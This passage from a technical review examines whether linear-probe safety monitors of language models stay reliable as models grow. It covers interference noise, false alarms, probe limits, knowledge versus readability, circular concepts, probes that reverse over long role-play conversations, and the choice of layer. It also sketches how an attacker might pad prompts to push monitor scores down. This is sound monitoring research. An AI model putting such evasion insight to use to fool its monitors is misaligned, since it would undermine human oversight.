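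s = f + (the sum of k overlaps)

In m dimensions, a direction's squared overlaps with the m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/m. Random overlaps are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and the sum of k of them is typically about √(k/m) in size.

The table shows this noise for a few cases and the false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.5, halfway between the concept's absence and its full strength. The rates assume that the noise follows a bell curve.

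| Other active concepts (k) | Width (m) | Typical noise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,096 | 0.156 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 100 | 8,192 | 0.110 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 200 | 8,192 | 0.156 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 400 | 8,192 | 0.221 | 1 in 85 |

Doubling the width makes the monitor far more reliable if k stays the same. If k doubles too, the gain disappears, and if k quadruples, the larger model is clearly harder to monitor. Small changes in noise have a large effect on the false alarm rate because false alarms come from the tail of the bell curve, which shrinks very quickly as the noise falls.

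Even one false alarm in 1,500 may be too many for a rare concept. If the concept occurs in one text in 10,000, the monitor raises about seven false alarms for each correct one. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces false alarms to about four in a million, but the monitor then misses about 3% of real cases. The 3% figure assumes that the concept always appears at full strength. At half strength, most cases would fall below the new threshold.

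The number of stored concepts, n, does not appear in √(k/m), but it has a small effect through the largest overlap between concept directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) includes a standard proof that random directions are unlikely to overlap by much more than 2√(ln n / m). The next table compares that figure with the root-mean-square overlap at a width of 4,096. The minimum root-mean-square overlap comes from a bound on total squared overlap that Shi and colleagues review, and it matches the formula that Liu and colleagues use.

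| Stored concepts (n) | Minimum average overlap | Average overlap, random directions | Worst overlap, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| 1 million | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.116 |
| 1 billion | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.142 |

Increasing the number of concepts from a million to a billion leaves the average overlap unchanged and raises the worst overlap by less than a quarter. A model could therefore learn far more concepts without becoming much harder to monitor, as long as each text still activated about as many of them as before.

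### What a trained probe can avoid

A trained probe can do better than one that reads along the concept's own direction, because it can tilt away from known sources of interference. Suppose harmful intent has the direction (1, 0) and violent fiction has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (1, 0) gives a harmless thriller a score of 0.6. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) still gives harmful intent a score of 1, but gives the thriller 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Violent fiction no longer affects the score, even though the two concept directions overlap as much as before.

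Garg and colleagues point out that a probe for one concept needs a direction nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' directions, but those directions don't need to be perpendicular to one another. They construct a case in which all the concept directions nearly coincide and linear probes can still read every concept.

The tilted weights (1, −0.75) have a length of 1.25, so the probe picks up 25% more noise from everything else in the activation than it would with (1, 0). Logistic regression can learn to tilt away from violent fiction if the labelled examples include harmless thrillers. The difference-of-means method can't if thrillers are equally common among the harmful and harmless examples, because they cancel out of the difference and the method returns (1, 0). Neither method removes interference from kinds of text that never appeared in training, so a monitor could fail on them.

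A probe also has a limited number of weights. With 4,096 of them, it can cancel at most 4,095 other directions exactly, while a model may store millions. Tilting therefore works against a few frequent sources of interference but not against many rare ones. Shi and colleagues show that when directions are spread evenly and all concepts vary equally and independently, the best linear readout has a squared error n/m times lower than a readout along each concept's own direction. AUROC stays the same, however, because the best readout here is just the own-direction readout multiplied by m/n, which shrinks every score without changing their order.

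Squared error can also make a monitor look worse than it is. With a million concepts and a width of 4,096, even the best readout in this evenly spread case leaves 99.6% of each concept's variance unexplained. Yet if 100 concepts are active at a time, a threshold of 0.5 misclassifies only about one text in 1,500. Each concept is then active in only one text in 10,000, so small errors on the other 9,999 texts add up to far more than the concept's variance.

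### How many concepts linear probes can read

Garg and colleagues distinguish two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of concept directions, while linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each concept's strength. They assume linear representation and ask how wide a layer must be for linear accessibility to hold for every stored concept, with an error below some tolerance ε for every combination of up to k active concepts.

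A width proportional to k² log n is enough. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, then k active concepts can shift a score by at most kμ, so it is sufficient to keep μ below ε/k. The worst overlap among random directions is about 2√(ln n / m), which gives

m ≈ 4k² ln n / ε²

They also proved that no other arrangement does much better, even if the probes can tilt. Under mild conditions, the layer's width must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) × log(n/k). In a narrower layer, any large enough group of concepts contains a pair in which one interferes with the other's probe by more than ε/k. With so many interfering pairs, at least one probe has 2k interfering concepts. At least k of these push its score in the same direction, so a text with k of those concepts active causes an error above ε.

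Nonlinear decoding needs much less width. Compressed sensing studies how to recover a list of n numbers, only k of them non-zero, from a small number of measurements. A classical result in that field shows that a width of about k ln(n/k) is enough. The decoder selects the list of concept strengths with the smallest total strength among all those that could have produced the activation. For a million stored concepts, doubling k from 10 to 20 raises k² ln n from about 1,400 to 5,500, but k ln(n/k) only from about 115 to 216. Both expressions leave out constant factors, so they can be used to compare growth but not to predict actual widths.

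Garg and colleagues proved that nearly the same k² lower bound applies to probes that only have to decide whether a concept is present. Passing the probe's score through ReLU or another function that preserves order doesn't help. To avoid the bound, a monitor would need a more thoroughly nonlinear decoder, and the compressed-sensing decoder requires the directions of all the other concepts, which nobody knows for a real model.

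The k² result is less discouraging for linear monitors than it looks, because it covers the worst case. At a width of 4,096, with a million random directions and an error tolerance of 0.5, the formula guarantees correct readings for only four active concepts. The earlier calculation allowed 100 active concepts, with one false alarm in 1,500, because random overlaps mostly cancel. Shi and colleagues point out that average accuracy can behave quite differently from a guarantee that covers every combination.

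The average case is probably the better guide for ordinary use, but an attacker might seek out the worst case. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment in which, as superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. An attacker might similarly fill a prompt with harmless concepts that all push a monitor's score down. Attackers usually control only the text, not the activations, so it is unclear how close they could get to the worst case.

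For ordinary text, a larger model is no harder to read if k grows no faster than width. In the worst case, k can grow only about as fast as the square root of width before the model becomes harder to read.

### What researchers have measured and what they assume

The best measurements in real models come from the output head, but they can't test the key step in the argument because the vocabulary is fixed, so the number of concepts there stays about the same as a family's models get larger. The head also has to pick out one next token, while a middle layer may represent many concepts at once. Shi and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues did not measure middle layers, which most monitors read.

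Even at the head, the evidence is only suggestive. Liu and colleagues describe their overlap data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to it. Their fit to the losses has 18 parameters, 16 of which are constants, one for each pairing of model family and dataset. An exponent near 1 could also have other explanations. They mention an earlier model in which loss falls as 1/m because a wider network averages over more noisy copies of the same computation, although they think that model applies mainly to networks with spare capacity.

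Real models show signs of interference elsewhere too. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the connections between concepts in different layers. When they trained the same toy network twice from different random starting points, the useful connections matched across the two runs, but those caused by interference did not. Earlier work at Anthropic found a similar pattern in a real one-layer language model. Olah and colleagues call their note very preliminary.

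They also mention that Anthropic trains dictionaries with tens of millions of entries and worry that it will eventually need billions. That would be a serious problem for anyone trying to list every concept in a model, but it matters much less for a linear monitor, because a hundredfold increase in stored concepts raises the worst overlap between them by only about an eighth.

The noise calculation's main assumptions are that directions are random and concepts occur independently. Training could make interference lower than the calculation predicts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, concepts that often occurred together tended to have directions at right angles, which removes interference where it would matter most. Shi and colleagues describe other toy networks in which related concepts have similar directions and help to reconstruct one another. That may help the network but make it harder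 for a monitor to separate harmful intent from a discussion of harm.

The model's own layers also read the residual stream through weighted sums, so interference that causes errors in a monitor can cause errors in the next layer too. Training therefore favors keeping concepts readable if later layers use them. This pressure is weaker for a concept that a monitor needs to detect but that has little effect on the model's predictions.

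Probe results are some evidence against the strong form of this view. Wu and Wei found that probe error fell with model size for all six of their safety concepts, so interference has not outweighed the benefits of scale in the models they tested. But interference could still be rising, because a stronger signal can make up for more noise. According to Liu and colleagues, growth from about 70 billion to 700 billion parameters also seems to come mainly from extra layers. If the width m stops growing while the number of active concepts k keeps rising, √(k/m) goes up.

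### How the number of active concepts grows

The two toy models differ in whether the number of concepts active at once grows with width. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, doubling the width (m) doubles the number of concepts that the network learns, if each concept is active equally often. The number active at once (k) then also doubles, so √(k/m) stays the same. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues kept the average number of active concepts at one at every width, so interference had to fall as width grew. When they varied that number separately, loss rose roughly in proportion to it. The 1/m improvement would therefore have disappeared if the number had grown in proportion to width.

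As real language models grow, they may represent more people and places without using more of these concepts for any given sentence. Or they may represent more about the same sentence, such as its tone, its likely source and the writer's intentions. Only the second kind of growth adds much interference.

In the models that Liu and colleagues examined, the number of parameters grows roughly as width to the power 2.5, so a model with ten times as many parameters is about 2.5 times as wide. Interference would increase only if k, the number of concepts active at once, were more than 2.5 times as large in the larger model.

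Counting active concepts is difficult because the count depends on the dictionary. A red car counts as two concepts if the dictionary has entries for "red" and "car", but as one if it also has an entry for "red car". *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proposes a way to recognise the right dictionary. If concepts occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation perfectly must use at least twice as many entries as the right one for some activation. Current dictionaries do not describe activations perfectly, so this doubling may be hard to detect.

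To settle the question, researchers would need to compare models of different widths from the same family, at similar depths and on the same texts, with dictionaries that describe each model equally well. Suppose a model with a width of 4,096 has 100 concepts active at once. If a model twice as wide has 150, the typical noise falls from 0.156 to 0.135, and if it has 250, the noise rises to 0.175.

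## The view that better probes mostly reflect better knowledge

On this view, truth probes do better on larger models mainly because larger models know more facts, not because they store truth differently. A simple calculation shows how much of the trend this could explain. Suppose a model knows a share q of the facts in a test. The probe gives high scores to statements the model knows to be true, low scores to those it knows to be false, and the same middling score to all the rest. It then ranks a true statement above a false one unless the model knows neither fact, in which case they tie. Ties count half, so

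probe error = (1 − q)² / 2

On the truth dataset, Wu and Wei measured an error of 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.056 on the largest. The formula gives those errors if the small model has learned 40% of the facts and the large one 67%. That difference is modest for models whose sizes differ by a factor of about 150, so better knowledge could account for the whole improvement.

### Three reasons for a rising score

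A probe's score can also rise because a larger model stores its knowledge more accessibly, for example by making truth stand out more from everything else in the activation. Or it can rise because a wider activation gives the probe more weights. Only more accessible storage would support the claim that larger models separate concepts more cleanly.

Probe size is probably the least important of the three. Error on OLMo-3 7B fell by more than half during training, while the model's width, and so the probe's size, stayed the same. More flexible probes didn't help either. Wu and Wei replaced the weighted sum with small neural networks of up to 256 hidden units and trained them on a million labels. Across 13 base models, the largest network lowered AUROC by 0.001 on average.

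That result also narrows what "more accessible" could mean. If small models encoded as many facts as large ones but represented truth nonlinearly, the neural network should have recovered some of what the linear probe missed. It didn't, at least at the layer tested.

Some evidence suggests that storage can improve without much new knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning, which is part of turning a base model into an assistant, trains the model to imitate example answers and probably teaches it few new facts. Yet with 1,000 labels, the last-token probe's error on OLMo-3 7B was 0.21 for the base model and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the versions trained further. With a million labels, further training reduced it only from 0.111 to 0.096. We'd expect a larger gain with few labels if the truth direction had become easier to find. But this comparison is between training stages, so it doesn't establish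 that storage improves with model size.

### What the usual controls remove

Wang and colleagues use control tasks in which each word has a random label. These guard against gains from a larger probe, because a probe can predict such labels only by memorising words. Suppose a probe scores 0.80 on the real task and 0.50 on the control task in a small model, and 0.90 and 0.70 in a large one. The real score has risen by 0.10, but selectivity, the difference between the two scores, has fallen from 0.30 to 0.20. The larger probe may just be better at memorising. Selectivity can't distinguish better knowledge from a more legible way of storing it, because either would raise the real score without changing the control score.

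Minimal pairs like Wu and Wei's keep a probe from relying on differences in vocabulary or topic, which larger models may also represent better. But they don't remove the effect of knowledge, because telling the true statement in a pair from the false one still depends on the model's knowledge.

A third kind of check tests whether a probe's score depends on nuisances, properties that differ from the concept but tend to occur with it. A score can depend on a nuisance and still have a perfect AUROC. Let T be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and define N the same way for the nuisance. The scores T and T + 0.5N both have an AUROC of 1, because each is at least 1 for every positive example and at most 0.5 for every negative one. But only T + 0.5N changes when the nuisance changes and the concept doesn't.

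Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how much an irrelevant opinion shifts probe scores in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. One set of probes scored whether restaurant reviews praised the service, and was trained on data in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Klein compared reviews with edited versions that reversed only the opinion of the food. On Qwen2.5-7B, nine probes had an AUROC statistically equivalent to the best. The edits moved their scores by 54% to 83% of the average score gap between reviews of good and bad service.

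Training on data in which concept and nuisance were uncorrelated removed most of the systematic effect. Klein also tried projecting the nuisance's directions out of the activations before fitting the probe. For a probe that distinguished surgeons from nurses, this reduced the effect of changing the person's gender from 22% of the gap to 7%, with no meaningful loss of AUROC. Klein did not compare model sizes, so we don't know whether probes on larger models rely on nuisances more or less.

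None of these checks holds knowledge fixed. Wu and Wei's sycophancy dataset comes closest, because it includes a fact only if the assistant version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model judged both the true and the false statement correctly. With the all-layer probe, error on these facts falls by 25% per doubling of model size, compared with 14% on the full truth dataset. If better knowledge were the whole explanation, error should fall more slowly on these facts than on the full dataset.

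This is the best evidence against the knowledge view, but many of the pairs that passed the filter may reflect lucky guesses, and larger models could still know those facts better. The filter kept 71,708 pairs, about 12% of those in the truth dataset, while a model guessing at random would judge both statements correctly in 25% of pairs. The two datasets also differ in format, with bare statements in one and conversations in the other.

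### Grammar and spelling

Researchers can use grammar to compare what a model knows with what a probe can read. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They fitted difference-of-means probes to last-layer activations at the final token of 1,600 sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. They then tested the probes on 67 datasets, each about one kind of error, such as the agreement error in "These dogs likes to jump". They counted a dataset as readable if the probe's accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. The share of readable datasets ranged from 13.4% for Pythia-14m to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

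Li and Kim measured each model's grammatical knowledge by how often it gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. All 25 models did better than chance. In small models, probes tested on the same pairs scored up to 13.4 percentage points lower than the models themselves. The gap narrowed with size and then reversed, with probes ahead by up to 6.9 points. The probes' scores rose faster with size than the models' own, which suggests that grammatical knowledge both improved and became more accessible to probes.

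The comparison isn't conclusive, because sentence probabilities also depend on word frequency and plausibility and may understate a model's grammatical knowledge. But the probes detected more than probability. When Li and Kim retrained them on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

Spelling is a useful test because even small models know a lot about it. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for properties such as a word's last letter. They read the activations at the word itself, in a sentence with no question about its spelling, and at the end of a prompt that asked for the letter. They then subtracted a baseline from each probe's accuracy. The baseline was the best accuracy that predictors could reach from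 features such as the word's length and the set of letters in it.

| Accuracy above baseline, last letter | Qwen3-0.6B | Phi-4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|
| At the word, no question asked | 0.307 | 0.344 |
| At the end of the question | 0.257 | 0.434 |

Probes at the word itself beat the baseline in every model, but their lead did not grow reliably with model size. About 70% of this signal was already present in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up before its first layer. The signal at the end of the question grew with model size, but only in the later layers. Acharya and colleagues ran no random-label control, so wider activations could explain some of this growth, although they should also have raised scores at the word.

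The larger models did not store noticeably more spelling information with each word, but linear probes could read more of it when a prompt asked about spelling. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the extra signal comes from new computation, from combining a word's several tokens, or from a format that suits linear probes better. If a model makes a property more readable only when a prompt asks about it, a monitor on ordinary traffic won't benefit, because users rarely ask whether their own requests are harmful.

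### Facts in the prompt and problem difficulty

Another way to limit the role of stored knowledge is to put the facts in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models a list of names, each paired with a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. The pairings changed on every trial, so facts from training couldn't help. With six pairs in the prompt, guessing among them gives an accuracy of 0.167. Probes at a fixed middle layer scored near or below that on the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 0.65 and 0.71 on the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion.

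Readability therefore rose sharply somewhere below one billion parameters and then barely changed. In a related test, the 1.4B and 6.9B models both answered correctly on about 32% of trials. This fits the knowledge view, which predicts that the probe stops improving when the model does. However, the plateau may be partly due to the choice of layer. In a second experiment on the 1.4B model, Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the layer using separate data, and the probe reached an accuracy of 0.97.

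Probes for problem difficulty improve with model size, but slowly. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models to predict how hard maths and programming problems are. They scored each probe by the rank correlation between its predictions and the difficulty labels, and fitted a power law to the gap between that correlation and a perfect 1.

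| Problems | Source of difficulty labels | Exponent | Doublings of model size to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces programming contests | human results | 0.066 | 15 |
| AMC maths competitions | human results | 0.045 | 22 |
| GSM8K school maths | language models' results | 0.020 | 50 |

On the AMC problems, the correlation rose only from 0.82 to 0.89, so even the smaller models represented difficulty well. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because Lugoloobi and Russell report each model's result at its best layer and token position, which favours models with more layers. Model size explains only 40% of the variation on the AMC problems and 12% on GSM8K.

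Greater capability can raise a probe's score even when the model's size is fixed. Lugoloobi and Russell trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model further on maths problems, rewarding correct answers. As the model's test accuracy rose, the probe for the difficulty of AMC problems improved, although its number of weights stayed the same.

### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can also improve by reading information that the model itself hardly uses. To test for use, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the output. One method removes a concept by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along its direction. If w is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

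h′ = h − (w · h)w

The researcher then runs the remaining layers on h′. If the model relied on that direction, its output should get worse. In steering, the opposite method, the researcher adds a direction and checks whether the output changes as expected.

Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B on trials where it had named the wrong task. They pushed the activation away from the model's answer and towards either the correct answer or the probe's answer. For comparison, they pushed it equally far in a random direction. The table shows how many errors each push corrected at three points in training.

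| Training step | Errors | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By the end of training, a push based on the probe's answer corrected 64% of the errors, compared with 8% for a random push. The directions can therefore control the output, but this doesn't show that the model relies on them when nobody intervenes. Lugoloobi and Russell made a small maths model's answers shorter and more accurate by pushing it towards "easy", but their result has the same limit.

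Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring how a model ordinarily uses a concept. They calculated how sensitive the model's prediction error is to small changes along the concept's directions, compared with random directions, and subtracted the same quantity for a control task. Probe scores usually rose throughout the training of two Pythia models. But for several concepts, including parts of speech, this sensitivity peaked early and then declined, though it stayed above zero. A concept can therefore become easier for a probe to read while the model's predictions become relatively less sensitive to it.

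### Does the source of the signal matter to a monitor?

One reply to the knowledge view is that a monitor only requires a readable signal, whatever its source. If a larger model knows more about dangerous chemicals and its monitor therefore catches more dangerous requests, the operator is better off. The monitor can work even if the model itself doesn't use the signal, provided the signal stays reliable.

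This reply works only while the model still has something to learn about the concept. In the formula at the start of this section, error reaches zero when q is 1, but a real probe on a fully informed model still makes mistakes because of noise and interference, which more knowledge can't reduce. For a concept that small models already master, a monitor improves with size only if larger models store the concept better. The spelling results at the word itself suggest they may not. The source of the signal therefore matters for predicting whether the next model will be easier to monitor.

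To settle the question, researchers would need to compare probe error across model sizes while holding task knowledge and probe size fixed. They could start with statements that every model in a family judges correctly in several different wordings, which would make lucky guesses rare. A model's yes-or-no answer is a convenient measure of its knowledge, but it can miss some of what the model knows. Ravulapalli and Chadha give the example of a model that always scores its first answer 0 and its second either −1 or −2, depending on the truth. This model always picks the first answer, but the truth can be read from the second score. A better test would use the scores of all the candidate answers.

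Fixing the probe's size is harder. Researchers could compress every activation to 896 numbers, the width of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but a random compression of the 72B model's 8,192 numbers would keep only about 11% of a concept direction's squared length on average, which would put the larger model at a disadvantage. Comparing models of equal width avoids this problem. The 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models both have a width of 5,120. Wu and Wei estimate that the last-token truth probe needs 65 labels on the 14B model and 63 on the 32B model to cover half the distance from chance to its floor, compared with 15 on the wider 72B model. More than doubling the number of parameters at a fixed width therefore made almost no difference to how many labels the probe needed, though this is only one pair of models.

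## Whether concepts stay linear, and where in the network they sit

Most linear monitors read one direction at one layer. As models grow, that approach could stop being enough even if the best possible probe keeps improving. A concept might take up several dimensions, its direction might change meaning partway through a conversation, or the best layer to probe might change.

### What a linear probe can read from a circle

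The days of the week are the standard example of a concept that doesn't fit on a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in order around a circle. Some two-dimensional features are just two concepts with one direction each, as latitude and longitude would be if they varied independently. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. A position on a circle can't be split this way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

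On a circle of radius 1, put Monday at (1, 0) and each later day another seventh of the way round. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives these scores:

| Day | Score |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday, so a monitor for a single day would work. A probe that points midway between Saturday and Sunday picks out the weekend in the same way. But the Monday probe gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, and no weighted sum of the two coordinates can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, which lie between them on the circle. To identify every day, we need a second probe with weights (0, 1), which gives Tuesday 0.78 and Sunday −0.78. The two scores together give the angle. Engels and colleagues fitted such a pair of probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine.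 They note that the circle is still linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of the activation space.

They also tested whether models use the circle. In prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The much smaller GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only eight correctly, about as many as guessing would.

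The circle may be less of a problem for linear monitors than it first seemed. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction almost perpendicular to the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to keep seven separate states on the circle and store the time of day elsewhere, mostly along a single direction that a linear probe could read.

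### Whether larger models use more dimensions

Few studies compare the shape of a concept across model sizes. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) tested which shape, such as a line, a circle or a set of clusters, best fits each of several concepts. The best-fitting shape stayed the same across sizes within a model family.

Even when concepts stay linear, the number of dimensions they occupy can grow with scale. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) computed a direction for each of 171 emotions in Google's Gemma 2 models and measured how the differences between these directions spread over the models' activation space.

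| Gemma 2 base model | Variance along the main direction | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 31.6% | 6.9 |
| 9B | 29.8% | 7.3 |
| 27B | 26.7% | 8.4 |

The effective number of directions is 1 divided by the sum of the squared variance shares, so k directions with equal shares give k. Hollowell had predicted the opposite trend, that larger models would have more variance on the main direction. Differences in training may explain part of the result, because Google trained the 27B model from scratch but trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one.

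The extra dimensions did not make emotions harder to read. The main direction matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is about equally well at every size, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.72 in the base models. A classifier that assigned each story to the emotion with the nearest average activation also did about equally well at every size. The 171 directions together spanning more of the space would matter for a monitor that tried to cover all emotions with one direction, but it doesn't matter much for a monitor of one emotion, which can use that emotion's own direction.

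A concept can also be present at a layer where the model's output head can't read it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied this head, which normally reads only the final activation, to earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B. On prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the head never gave the next item before layer 18, while a small nonlinear network trained on layer 5 recovered it 91% of the time. The concept may still be linear at layer 5, because the output head is one fixed set of weights and a linear probe trained on that layer might succeed. Across five Pythia models, the head's best accuracy, averaged over concepts, rose from 0.055 at 160 million parameters to 0.118 at 6.9 billion, with little change after 2.8 billion.

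### Directions that change during a conversation

Context can shift a score even if the concept's direction stays the same. When Gupta and colleagues looked at weekdays in ordinary web text, activations for the same day were typically 0.65 circle radii from that day's average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of this scatter came from earlier text moving all seven days together. Subtracting the shared movement reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. A monitor with a fixed threshold can't make that correction, because it doesn't measure how far the earlier text has moved the score.

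A conversation can reverse what a direction indicates. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They first tested a conversation in which a user told the model it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of each correct answer. Within a few turns, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was expected to give, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data, still labeled by which answers were factually true.

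The new probe handled opposite day but failed in other conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it claims spiritual powers and finally calls itself a god. The probe's scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but its scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed, so the answer that was factual at the start scored as less factual by the end. When the replayed text had two AIs argue about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar topics had much less effect, which suggests the reversal depends on the role the model is playing.

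The effect was weaker in the 12B model, and the 4B model changed little. If this pattern is general, a probe tested on short prompts could become less reliable in long conversations as models grow, even while its score on short prompts improves. The evidence comes from three model sizes in one family and a small number of conversations. Lampinen and colleagues could not repeat the longer tests on Qwen3 14B because it did not answer the harder questions reliably even without a conversation. They did not test whether training a probe on many long conversations would solve the problem.

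### A linear approximation of the layers

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, report that a simple linear model describes larger networks better than smaller ones. For each prompt, they held the activations of all earlier tokens fixed and gave the last token's activation at one layer a small push along a concept direction, such as the one for toxic text. That layer's gain is the resulting change in the concept's score at the last layer, divided by the size of the push.

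To measure every gain directly, they had to run the full network again for each layer. Their surrogate predicts the gains instead. It tracks only 32 directions at each layer, including the concept direction, and replaces layer ℓ with a 32-by-32 matrix A_ℓ. In a network with L layers, numbered from 0, the predicted gain at layer k is

g_k ≈ c · A_(L−1) ⋯ A_(k+1) A_k v

where v is the push along the concept direction and c reads the concept's score at the end. Nettasinghe and Joseph then compared predicted and measured gains across layers on ten tasks, including sentiment, irony and hate speech.

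| Model | Parameters | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 355 million | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 774 million | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The surrogate had 32 dimensions in every case, which is 4% of the smallest model's width and 2.5% of the largest's. Its better predictions for larger models therefore don't come from covering a larger share of the space. The trend holds on average across tasks, but not for every task.

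These results are about computation through the layers, not how the model stores concepts. Nettasinghe and Joseph calculated the matrices around particular prompts and used small pushes, and most smooth functions are nearly linear over a short enough distance. The agreement also doesn't depend on whether the concept direction separates positive from negative examples, so even a direction computed from random labels could have a predictable effect on later layers, although it would be useless to a monitor. The surrogate is more relevant to steering, where it helped the researchers choose which layers to push.

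The models are also old and small. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and GPT-2-large has about 1% as many parameters as the largest Qwen2.5 model. The trend covers three sizes from one family, and most of the improvement is between the last two, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### Does the best layer move?

A monitor's builder has to choose a layer, usually by training probes at many layers and keeping the best. The choice for one model would carry over to the next if the best layer always sat at the same fraction of the network's depth. That fraction is roughly constant in Qwen2.5, where Wu and Wei found the best layer for their last-token probe between 64% and 80% of the way through the network at all seven sizes. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the best layer for answer correctness was 56% to 70% of the way through in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.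 The shallowest depth it tested was about 60%, so it could not have found a much earlier peak.

The pattern is different for hallucination, meaning false statements that a model makes up. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), the median best layer for hallucination probes at the last token before the answer was at 68% of depth in Qwen3 0.6B, 69% in the 8B model and 83% in the 32B model. Counted from the end, it was more stable, at 9, 11 and 11 layers before the last. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) also tested hallucination probes and found that the best layer was often later in larger models, but it was at 25% of depth in Pythia 6.9B and 47% in Pythia 1.4B.

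The best layer can also appear to move because of noise. If many layers score nearly the same, a little noise can put the top score at a very different depth. In three models tested in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), AUROC varied by at most 0.04 from three eighths of the way through the network onwards. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) found a similar plateau for personality traits, starting about a fifth of the way through, with nearly the same curve at different model sizes between 2 and 8 billion parameters. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) gives 12 concepts a "handoff" depth in eight Pythia models. Under one convention for defining that depth, the average falls from 63% of the way through the smallest model to 41% in the largest, but the direction of the trend depends on the convention.

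When the layer does matter, probing the same layer position in every model can create a false trend with scale or exaggerate a real one. In Wu and Wei's tests, reading the last layer instead of the best one raised probe error by 0.084 on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model but by only 0.018 on the 72B model. Always using the last layer would therefore overstate the improvement from the smaller model to the larger by 0.066.

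Rounding a layer number up or down can change how much a result appears to depend on scale. Hollowell read each Gemma 2 model two thirds of the way through, which falls between layers 17 and 18 in the 26-layer 2B model. At layer 17, the 2B model's second main direction had a correlation of 0.499 with human ratings of how intense each emotion is, and this correlation rose by 0.168 from the 2B to the 27B base model. At layer 18, the 2B model's correlation was 0.656, and the rise shrank to 0.012. Monitors that combine several layers, like the ensembles Nordby and colleagues tested, depend less on this choice.

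### The dispute over evaluation awareness

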